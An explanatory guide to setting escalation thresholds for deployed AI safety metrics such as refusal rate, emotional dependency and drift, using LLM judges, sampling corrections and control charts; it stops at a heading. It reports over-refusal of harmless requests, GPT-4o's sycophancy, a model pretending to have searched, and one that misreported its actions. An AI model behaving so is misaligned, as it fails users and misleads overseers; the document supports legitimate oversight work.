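# How to set defensible escalation thresholds for continuous behavioral safety metrics

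## The decision: what a behavioral metric is and what an alarm should lead to

A behavioral safety metric is a number, tracked over time, that summarizes how a deployed AI model behaves, or how its users respond to it, in ways that bear on harm. Companies that run chatbots and other language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce replies) track metrics such as how often the model declines a request, how much its behavior has changed since the last version, and how many users seem to depend on it emotionally. An escalation threshold is the value or pattern of a metric at which a specified response is due. This may be an investigation, a mitigation such as a new standing instruction to the model, or a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.

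Factories, drug regulators and hospitals have set thresholds like these for decades, but AI companies have no settled practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports practitioners' views for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops on the subject in 2025. Participants wanted baselines (the period, model version or fixed level to compare a metric against) and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. One participant also found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

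These metrics are continuous in two senses. First, they vary on a continuous scale. A refusal rate can be 3.0%, 3.1% or anything between, so no natural break separates good from bad and somebody has to choose the line. Second, the company monitors them continuously, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time. If a rule has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of daily checks is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

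### Refusal rate, dependency and drift

Refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A model can do harm by refusing harmless requests or by answering harmful ones, and the overall rate can hide both. Suppose two versions of a model each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. The older version refuses 18 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones, while the newer version refuses 8 harmful requests and 22 harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate of 3.0%, but the newer version answers more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones.

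Refusals can also distort other safety scores. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight model releases, put refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale. Anthropic's Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores. Newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. A company has to count refusals separately to know whether a low harmfulness score comes from safe answers or from refusals.

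A dependency metric counts signs of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that the share of weekly users who show possible signs is five times the share of messages that do. The share of users seems the better basis for a threshold, because reliance builds up over weeks and few single messages would reveal it. A higher value indicates more harm, but a fall is not always an improvement, because the most attached users may have left for another product.

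Drift is a lasting change in a model's behavior, or in the traffic it receives, relative to a stated baseline. It can happen without any visible event, since, as Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out, providers update models under unchanged names. One simple measure comes from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely:

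$$D = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of requests in a fixed test set, each put to both one version of the system and the next, and *k* is the number of requests for which the type of outcome differs between the two versions. The possible outcomes are answering, abstaining, passing the request to a human or taking an action. For the two models with identical refusal rates above, *D* is at least 2%, because at least 10 harmful and 10 harmless requests must have changed from refused to not refused or the reverse. The drift statistic can therefore be used to detect a change that isn't visible in the overall refusal rate.

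*D* does not show whether a change is harmful. An update may improve outcomes, and *RADE* treats a nonzero value as a list of requests to inspect. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives examples of mixed changes, such as a model that invents fewer facts but refuses more often, or one that becomes warmer but also more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree). A threshold on drift alone can therefore justify an investigation, but it seems insufficient to justify a rollback without a further measure of whether the change did harm.

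### From an alarm to an action

Individual alerts and aggregate alarms need separate rules. An individual alert concerns one conversation or one person, and it should lead to help for somebody. OpenAI, for example, sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and has been adding notifications to a contact the user chooses. An aggregate alarm means that a metric computed over thousands or millions of a model's conversations has crossed its threshold, and it should lead to a check of what changed in the model, the traffic or the measuring instrument. A thousand individual alerts in a day may be normal for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and an aggregate alarm can be well founded even if nobody can point to one conversation that went badly wrong.

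The alarm is also separate from the action, which is a decision with its own downsides. An alarm occurs when a metric crosses a threshold, and one metric can have several thresholds, with a low one that opens an investigation and a much higher one that starts a rollback. Teams that don't separate alarms from actions tend to set a single threshold high enough to justify the most drastic response, so they learn of smaller problems late.

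How strong a response an alarm should trigger depends on how often such alarms are right. Suppose a company checks 20 metrics once a week for 50 weeks, for a total of 1,000 checks. In 20 of those checks, a harmful change has occurred. The alarm goes off in 16 of these 20 and in 49 of the other 980.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful changes that raise an alarm | 16 of 20, or 80% |
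| Specificity | Share of harmless checks that stay quiet | 931 of 980, or 95% |
| False alarm | An alarm when nothing harmful has changed | 49, about one a week |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that turn out to be real | 16 of 65, about 25% |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a harmful change to the alarm | Needs dates as well as counts |

Positive predictive value is the figure that the person on call experiences, and it depends on how common real trouble is. If *p* is the share of checks with a harmful change, then

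$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

With *p* at 2%, this gives the 25% in the table. If harmful changes were ten times rarer and the rule stayed the same, the probability would fall to about 3%. A 25% chance of a harmful change may justify an investigation that takes an afternoon, but rolling back at those odds would withdraw three sound models for every bad one.

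Rarity is an even bigger problem for individual alerts. OpenAI compares its search for unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, a test of a million people finds 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 who are well. A metric that counts such flags can still be useful for comparison over time if the false-positive rate holds steady, but it will change very little even when the disease becomes much more common. If the disease doubled in frequency, the share of people flagged would rise from 1.01% to 1.02%.

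Raising a threshold usually reduces false alarms, but it also lowers sensitivity and delays detection. No setting avoids this trade-off, so the choice needs reasons that other people can examine.

### What makes a threshold defensible

The most basic requirement is that the company choose the threshold before seeing the data it will apply to. After a launch, the people reading the chart are often those who wanted the launch, and a rise of half a percentage point has many innocent explanations. If the threshold was set in advance, people can still offer those explanations, but someone has to write them down.

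A threshold also needs a known error rate. Kaplan asks how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Models answer differently each time, and the AI system that grades the answers makes mistakes. With 1,000 answers from each version, the rise is from 4 misaligned answers to 9, and two samples from one unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five from sampling alone. Unless a company knows how often its alarm would go off without a real change in the model, it can't judge what an alarm means or explain it to its regulator.

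An alarm's error rate measures only how often the alarm is wrong about whether the metric has moved. To judge whether the movement matters, the company needs evidence that connects the metric to harm and an estimate of the consequences of each response when the alarm is right and when it is wrong. If the company sets a rollback threshold without considering the consequences of a needless rollback, it will probably abandon the threshold after the first false alarm.

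The last requirement is that outsiders be able to review the rule, including the metric, the baseline, the threshold value, the required response and the record of what happened. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former technology officials of US agencies reviewed a failed update to ChatGPT. They had to leave open which safety metrics OpenAI used, how the update had scored, how that compared with earlier models, and what the performance threshold for deployment had been.

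### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That update is the best-documented case of a behavioral failure that a company's metrics missed. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The new update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

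Before launch, the update went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. In A/B tests, which give a candidate model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Finally, expert testers inside the company talked with the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style.

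OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no deployment evaluation that measured it. The rule was in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly went against it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made either part of its launch process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favorable A/B results and launched the model.

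The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, according to The Decoder (2025), and paying users followed on Tuesday. OpenAI had a clear diagnosis about three days after users were first exposed to the model, and it completed the rollback about five days after that first exposure.

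OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law collected users' reports, including one that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. There had been earlier hints of trouble, but they came in emails to executives, which do not appear on a dashboard. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

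The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same title, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. He was right in hindsight, but his view is incomplete as a rule for the next launch, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. If they do so at every second launch, their unease has a low positive predictive value and is a better reason for a closer look than for a veto.

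OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was proxy measurements or qualitative signals, and to add sycophancy tests. Some evidence suggests that its practice changed. In September 2026 it withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting what it had done. In this case, OpenAI had relevant numbers and a baseline before the planned release.

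In April 2025, OpenAI had neither a metric nor a threshold for sycophancy, and thresholds on other metrics would probably not have helped. A flattering answer is not a refusal, so the refusal rate would probably have changed little. The *RADE* drift statistic cannot detect a change in content when the outcome type stays the same, and both versions of GPT-4o answered. Dependency might have risen, but over weeks, long after the launch decision. User approval was favorable, so a threshold meant to catch a fall in approval would not have triggered.

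## Measuring the behavior well enough to set a threshold on it

In October 2025, six months after rolling back the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published figures on emotional reliance, which had played no part in the decision to launch it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

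To produce a behavioral metric, a company has to define the behavior, choose a denominator, sample its traffic, label the sample and check the labels against human judgment. A change at any of these steps can move the metric as far as a real change in users would, so the company has to settle them before it picks a threshold.

### Definition and denominator

OpenAI uses written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed taxonomy for companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Because there is no standard for how much emotional support is too much, the paper defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The taxonomy lists 14 such behaviors that an annotator can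 find in a transcript. It lists 35 kinds of harm separately, so whether reliance leads to harm remains an empirical question.

Five annotators applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika. Two mild behaviors, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances of overreliance. Claiming exclusivity, having no need to talk to others, and returning compulsively together made up 1.3%. If these more serious behaviors doubled, the total would rise by only about 1%, so a company with a threshold on the total could miss the increase. A company that worries most about these behaviors needs to count them separately, even though such a small count will be noisy.

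The choice of denominator matters just as much. The annotators found at least one of the 14 behaviors in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the flagged messages, and one of them contained nearly a quarter (294 of 1,243). The share of messages flagged therefore mostly reflects a few heavy users.

Measuring the share of users flagged gives each person equal weight, but the share rises as users send more messages. Suppose a company counts a user after a single flag, and its labeling system wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. Someone who sends 20 messages a week then has a 0.2% chance of a false flag, already more than OpenAI's estimate for attachment, and someone who sends 30 has a 0.3% chance. The company can avoid this effect of activity by labeling the same number of messages for every user, or by labeling each user's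 week as a whole.

### Sampling the traffic

When a behavior is rare, a plain random sample spends nearly all its labels on harmless cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest gets around this. Every day it estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. A separate model gives each item a risk score, and the system draws risky and widely seen items more often. It then corrects for the uneven draw:

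$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Here *C* is the number of views of a sampled item, *Y* is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the probability of drawing it. An item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The method raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples 6- to 11-fold.

A chatbot company could sample users the same way, setting *C* to 1 for everyone and getting the risk score from a classifier that takes little compute. Every user needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss people whose signs the classifier doesn't detect.

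Some users will be missing from the sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, excluded temporary chats, business accounts and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. People who discuss private troubles may be especially likely to use temporary chats. If so, a new privacy setting could shift a dependency metric by changing who is sampled, even if users' dependency stayed the same.

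The margin of error has to reflect the number of users. If the true share is 0.15%, a simple random sample of 10,000 users will contain 15 cases on average, with a 95% margin of about 0.08 percentage points either way. If the company samples messages instead and treats 50 messages from one person as 50 independent observations, its margin will be too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole users at random many times and recompute the estimate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers in the same way in a study of peer reviews.

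### Judge errors and a rare behavior

Most companies label their samples with an LLM judge, a language model that receives the definition and a conversation and returns a label. This cut Pinterest's labeling costs more than tenfold. LLM judges also add errors, and for rare behaviors, false positives matter most. The table shows a judge with 80% sensitivity in three situations.

| | Starting point | The judge slips | Users change |
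|---|---|---|---|
| True share of users | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.275% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Share flagged | 0.22% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| Flagged users who are real cases | 55% | 38% | 69% |

If specificity falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the flagged share rises by about 45% even though no one's behavior has changed. A real 83% rise in the number of attached users would increase the flagged share by the same amount. Human review of flagged users can distinguish the two, because the proportion that reviewers confirm falls if specificity has dropped and rises if more users are attached. The drop in specificity would lower that proportion from 55% to 38%, and about 130 reviews before and 130 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Detecting the drop from a random sample of harmless cases instead would take about 23,500 reviews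 in each period.

Similarly, when an alert fires at Pinterest, staff relabel the same sample and send the most influential positives to policy experts before they accept that the metric has really changed.

Reviewing only flagged cases does not reveal the ones a judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live product that caught only about a fifth of known defects, and warns that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. Reviewers therefore also need to check some unflagged cases, although finding a single missed case there can change the estimate substantially. In the example, one missed case among 1,000 unflagged users would raise the estimated true share from 0.12% to 0.22%. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, had this problem when it projected 83 human labels onto 16,822 responses. The judge put the harmful share at 94.8%, while the human labels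 implied 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%.

If a company knows its judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the flagged share, *q*₀ the specificity and *q*₁ the sensitivity. At the starting point in the table, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.15% from the flagged share of 0.22%. But if specificity has fallen to 99.8% and the company still enters 99.9%, the corrected estimate is 0.275%. The raw series then shows a false rise of 45% and the corrected series one of 83%, so correcting with outdated error rates can make a false alarm more likely.

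The correction also needs far more human labels than most audits collect. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The judge labels *n* cases, and people label *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful ones to estimate its error rates. For a rare behavior, uncertainty about sensitivity (the share of harmful cases the judge flags) has almost no effect on the corrected rate, so most of the human labels should go to harmless cases, which are used to estimate specificity. With 1,000 harmless cases, uncertainty about specificity alone gives an estimate of 0.15% a margin of roughly 0.25 percentage points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity on one dataset was estimated from three human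 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the table's example it is nearly half the measured rate, so their rule would call for the correction. Even so, the raw flagged share seems a safer basis for an alarm when read alongside the share that reviewers confirm. The corrected figure is more useful for reporting how common the behavior is.

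A judge's error rates can also depend on which model's conversations it reads. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where that condition failed. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's, where 1.00 is no better than chance. Applying one set of error rates to both models could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. A company should therefore collect new human labels after each release, especially if the new model writes in a different style.

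Human reviewers disagree too. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether a model's reply was desirable. That figure doesn't measure how well they would agree on which users are attached. Raw agreement isn't very informative for rare behaviors, because two reviewers who each flag 0.15% of users at random will agree 99.7% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Its median across their reliance behaviors was 0.73.

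OpenAI acknowledges a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), but its post gives neither figure. If 0.15% were the raw share flagged by a judge like the one in the table, the true share would be about 0.06%.

### Production rates and hard test sets

OpenAI also publishes test-set scores, which can be mistaken for prevalence figures. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in its August version and 0.976 after an update on October 3. The score is the share of replies that an automated grader found free of disallowed content. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

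On this test, the failure rate fell by 95%. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in production. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. These three figures describe the model's replies, so the 0.15%, which describes users, could have stayed the same throughout.

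A test built from an old model's failures also exaggerates a new model's improvement, because even a model that was different but no safer would fail on fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says earlier models score poorly on its jailbreak tests partly because OpenAI's attack systems wrote the prompts against those models. Jailbreak prompts are meant to get past a model's safety training.

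Tests on hard prompts predicted production rates poorly in the study by Williams and colleagues. In 13 cases, the production rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The hard tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, barely better than chance, while replaying ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. Hard tests are still necessary for very rare failures, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. A company can reasonably block a launch over a hard-test score, but it should not use that score to set a threshold on the share of users or messages affected.

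### Two series for refusals

A company needs one series for the share of harmless requests its model refuses and another for the share of harmful requests the model answers, because two models can have the same overall refusal rate and differ on both. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. It also notes that training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic reports both rates for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI plots one against the other for GPT-6 Astra.

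The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests:

$$R = h\,r_H + (1-h)\,r_B$$

Here *h* is the harmful share of requests, *r*_H the refusal rate on harmful requests and *r*_B the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones will refuse 3.0% of all requests if 2% of them are harmful. If a news story or a group of attackers pushes the harmful share to 4%, the overall refusal rate rises to 4.8%, although the model has not changed.

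The mix of requests and the unit of counting can greatly change such a rate, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows. When its safety filters catch a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, and that another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A company has to choose between these methods when it defines its metric, and decide how to count evasive replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, counts both direct and indirect refusals.

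Live traffic is a poor source for the series on harmful requests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the model answers 2 of them, a true rate of 10%. A judge that correctly labels all 20 but also mislabels 1% of harmless requests as harmful will add about 10 harmless requests to those 20. If the model answers nearly all of the added requests, the measured rate is 39%. A fixed set of requests labeled by people is a better source for this series.

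Public prompt sets exist for measuring over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. OR-Bench's original refusal detector works only in English, so the study used French and German word lists compiled from the models' own replies.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic test sets close to saturated, which leaves little room to measure improvement. It counts a refusal only when two judges from different model families agree, and it records blocks by a provider's safety filter separately. Small changes in prompt wording also affect refusal rates. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older open models refused 40% to 74% of requests to rate offensiveness when the prompt left them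 free to decline, and refused less when it pressed them to answer. A company should therefore keep the wording fixed, including the system prompt.

### Replaying fixed prompts

With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators can also distinguish a change in the model from a change in the traffic. Williams and colleagues take past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then apply the same graders to the simulated replies and, after release, to real ones.

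Suppose the old model refused 3.0% of last month's requests, and the new model refuses 4.6% of this month's. The company replays last month's requests through the new model, which refuses 3.4% of them. The change of model accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the rise, and the change in traffic accounts for the other 1.2. With the two-sided refusal metric, the company would make this comparison separately for harmful and harmless requests.

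The replay has to reproduce production conditions. Williams and colleagues tracked calculator hacking, their term for when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the replay system and the live product. A company can look for such differences by replaying the current model on its own recent traffic and checking that the replayed rate matches the live one.

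Replay is less useful for measuring dependency. Because the users' messages are fixed, it can test how a new model responds to people who already seem attached, but it can't show whether the model would make more people attached over several weeks.

### Freezing the judge and the definition

A new version of the judge can shift a metric in either direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were specific to each proposal. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version changes in essay scoring and also found no consistent direction, so no standard adjustment for newer judges will work.

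Freezing the judge's version and instructions is an obvious precaution, but it removes only one source of variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a frozen judge's rankings still varied between runs, and that how stable they were depended on the judge's version. Providers also update and retire models, so a company will eventually have to switch judges.

An anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled cases that the current judge rescores at regular intervals, can show when the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that a change in the product cannot affect these scores, because the cases never change. In Li's tests, the method attributed an unannounced version change to the judge in all 60 runs. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 anchor calls before switching judges. If only the average score has moved, the company can recalibrate. If the ranking of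 cases has changed, it has to rescore the old cases. If the new judge no longer separates good cases from bad, the company should not use it.

Two hundred ordinary cases will not reveal a drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%. The anchor set for a rare behavior should therefore contain mostly borderline harmless cases, where false positives are most likely. Anchors also can't detect the problem Fiedler found, in which an unchanged judge makes different errors on a new model's writing. Pinterest addresses both risks by rechecking its judge on expert-labeled cases and sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

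Definitions need version numbers as well. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones, because its taxonomies and tools will change. If the measured rate of attachment was 0.15% under the old taxonomy and 0.20% under a new one, the difference would not show that attachment had risen. Pinterest stores each day's sample with its labels and the versions of the policy, prompt and model. It periodically relabels old samples to keep the series comparable. A chatbot company that has deleted old conversations for privacy reasons can apply both definitions to current traffic for a few weeks and estimate the difference between the resulting rates.

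The quality of the measurement limits how tight a threshold can be. Pinterest alerts an on-call employee when a weekly shift exceeds the smallest change its sample can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the average in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day movement in many areas came more from ambiguous cases and changes in topic than from sampling error, so buying more labels in those areas would not justify a tighter threshold.

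## Control charts: detecting a departure from the model's own baseline

Pinterest alerts its staff when a metric moves further than its usual noise would explain. Factories have used the same principle since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. The chart became the foundation of statistical process control, in which operators track a process's output over time and look for a cause when the output leaves its normal range.

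Shewhart distinguished common causes of variation, which are always present in the process, from assignable or special causes, which are disruptions that someone can find and remove. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an eleven-year-old who recorded when his school bus arrived each morning for about five weeks. The average was 8:19, and the chart's limits were roughly 8:10 and 8:27. Only two arrivals fell outside the limits, one when the bus's door opener was broken and one when there was a new driver. Traffic, weather and boarding times accounted for the rest of the variation, so investigating an 8:21 arrival would have revealed little. According to the chapter, overreacting to common causes may make things worse. For example, a team that edits the system prompt after every small rise in refusals adds variation of its own.

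### The proportion chart

A control chart has a center line at the baseline average and a limit three standard deviations (three sigma) to either side. For a share, such as a refusal rate, the limits are

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

where *p̄* is the baseline share and *n* the number of conversations judged each day. Suppose a model refuses 4.0% of requests and the company judges 10,000 conversations a day. One standard deviation is 0.196 percentage points, so the limits are 3.41% and 4.59%. A day at 4.5% needs no explanation, while a day at 4.7% does. A day at 3.3% also raises an alarm, which suits a metric that can be too low as well as too high. The same arithmetic applies if the company keeps separate charts for harmful and harmless requests.

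The formula assumes that sampling is the only source of variation, and with very large samples that assumption fails. If the company judges 5 million conversations a day, the limits shrink to about 3.97% and 4.03%. Suppose people ask for different things at work and at home, so the model refuses 4.1% of requests on weekdays and 3.75% at weekends. The average is still 4.0%, but every day falls outside the limits.

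Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes the usual correction, which the statistician Laney proposed:

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\,\sigma_p\,\sigma_z, \qquad \sigma_z = \frac{\overline{R}}{1.128}$$

Here *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation from the first formula. To calculate *σ*_z, the company divides each day's distance from the center line by *σ*ₚ, finds the average difference *R̄* between consecutive days, and divides *R̄* by 1.128, which converts an average difference into a standard deviation. If sampling is the only source of variation, *σ*_z is about 1 and the limits stay about where they were. In the weekday example, *σ*_z is about 10 and the limits widen to 3.73% and 4.27%.

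That stops the false alarms, but it treats the weekly pattern as noise. A Saturday at 4.1% would be well above the usual 3.75% and still fall inside the limits. The company should therefore subtract each weekday's usual value first and apply Laney's correction to what remains. If the remaining day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, judging 5 million conversations a day instead of 1 million narrows the limits only from about ±0.16 points to ±0.15.

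Hospitals have the same problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 institutions treating heart patients. Several were outliers before the correction for overdispersion, but only two were afterwards, one doing worse than expected and one doing better. A team can easily check whether it needs a correction. In *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project to improve hospitals' use of intravenous fluids, the team compared the observed variation with what sampling alone would produce and switched to Laney's chart only after finding significantly more.

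Changes in sample size can also mislead. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) plots monthly blood-sugar averages from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. April 2020 appeared to be a special cause on a chart that ignored the number of patients. Far fewer children came that month because it was the first of lockdown, and the point was unremarkable once the limits allowed for the smaller sample. A chatbot company would face the same problem when its sample shrinks on public holidays or when its labeling budget runs short.

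### How long a chart takes to raise an alarm

The standard measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the expected number of points before an alarm. It should be long while the process is unchanged and short after a change. With three-sigma limits and normally distributed data, a point from an unchanged process falls outside the limits 0.27% of the time, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. That is about one false alarm a year on a daily chart and one every 15 days on an hourly chart. Individual run lengths vary widely, and half of all daily charts will have their first false alarm within about 256 days.

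A three-sigma chart is slow to detect small changes. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, each new point has a 2.3% chance of falling outside the control limits, and the average delay is 44 points. In the refusal example, a one-sigma shift raises the rate from 4.0% to about 4.2%. If a product has 5 million conversations a day and the company judges 10,000 of them, that shift means about 9,800 extra refusals a day, or an average of about 430,000 before the chart raises an alarm.

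The traditional remedy is to add run rules, which flag unlikely patterns inside the limits. The Western Electric rules of the 1930s include seven points in a row on one side of the center line and seven in a row rising or falling. Each rule adds false alarms. Seven in a row on one side will occur by chance after 127 points on average, and eight in a row after 255. *Shewhart ARL*, from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, gives the combined effect of eight common tests. Together, the tests detect a one-sigma shift in about 9.7 points instead of 44, but the average run length of an unchanged process falls from 370 to about 88.

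*Closing the Fluid Gap* required eight points in a row and also an explanation for the change, such as an intervention at the same time. That rule is sensible for judging whether a planned improvement worked, but it would be a poor rule for a safety alarm, because a company most needs to hear about unplanned changes.

### CUSUM and EWMA charts

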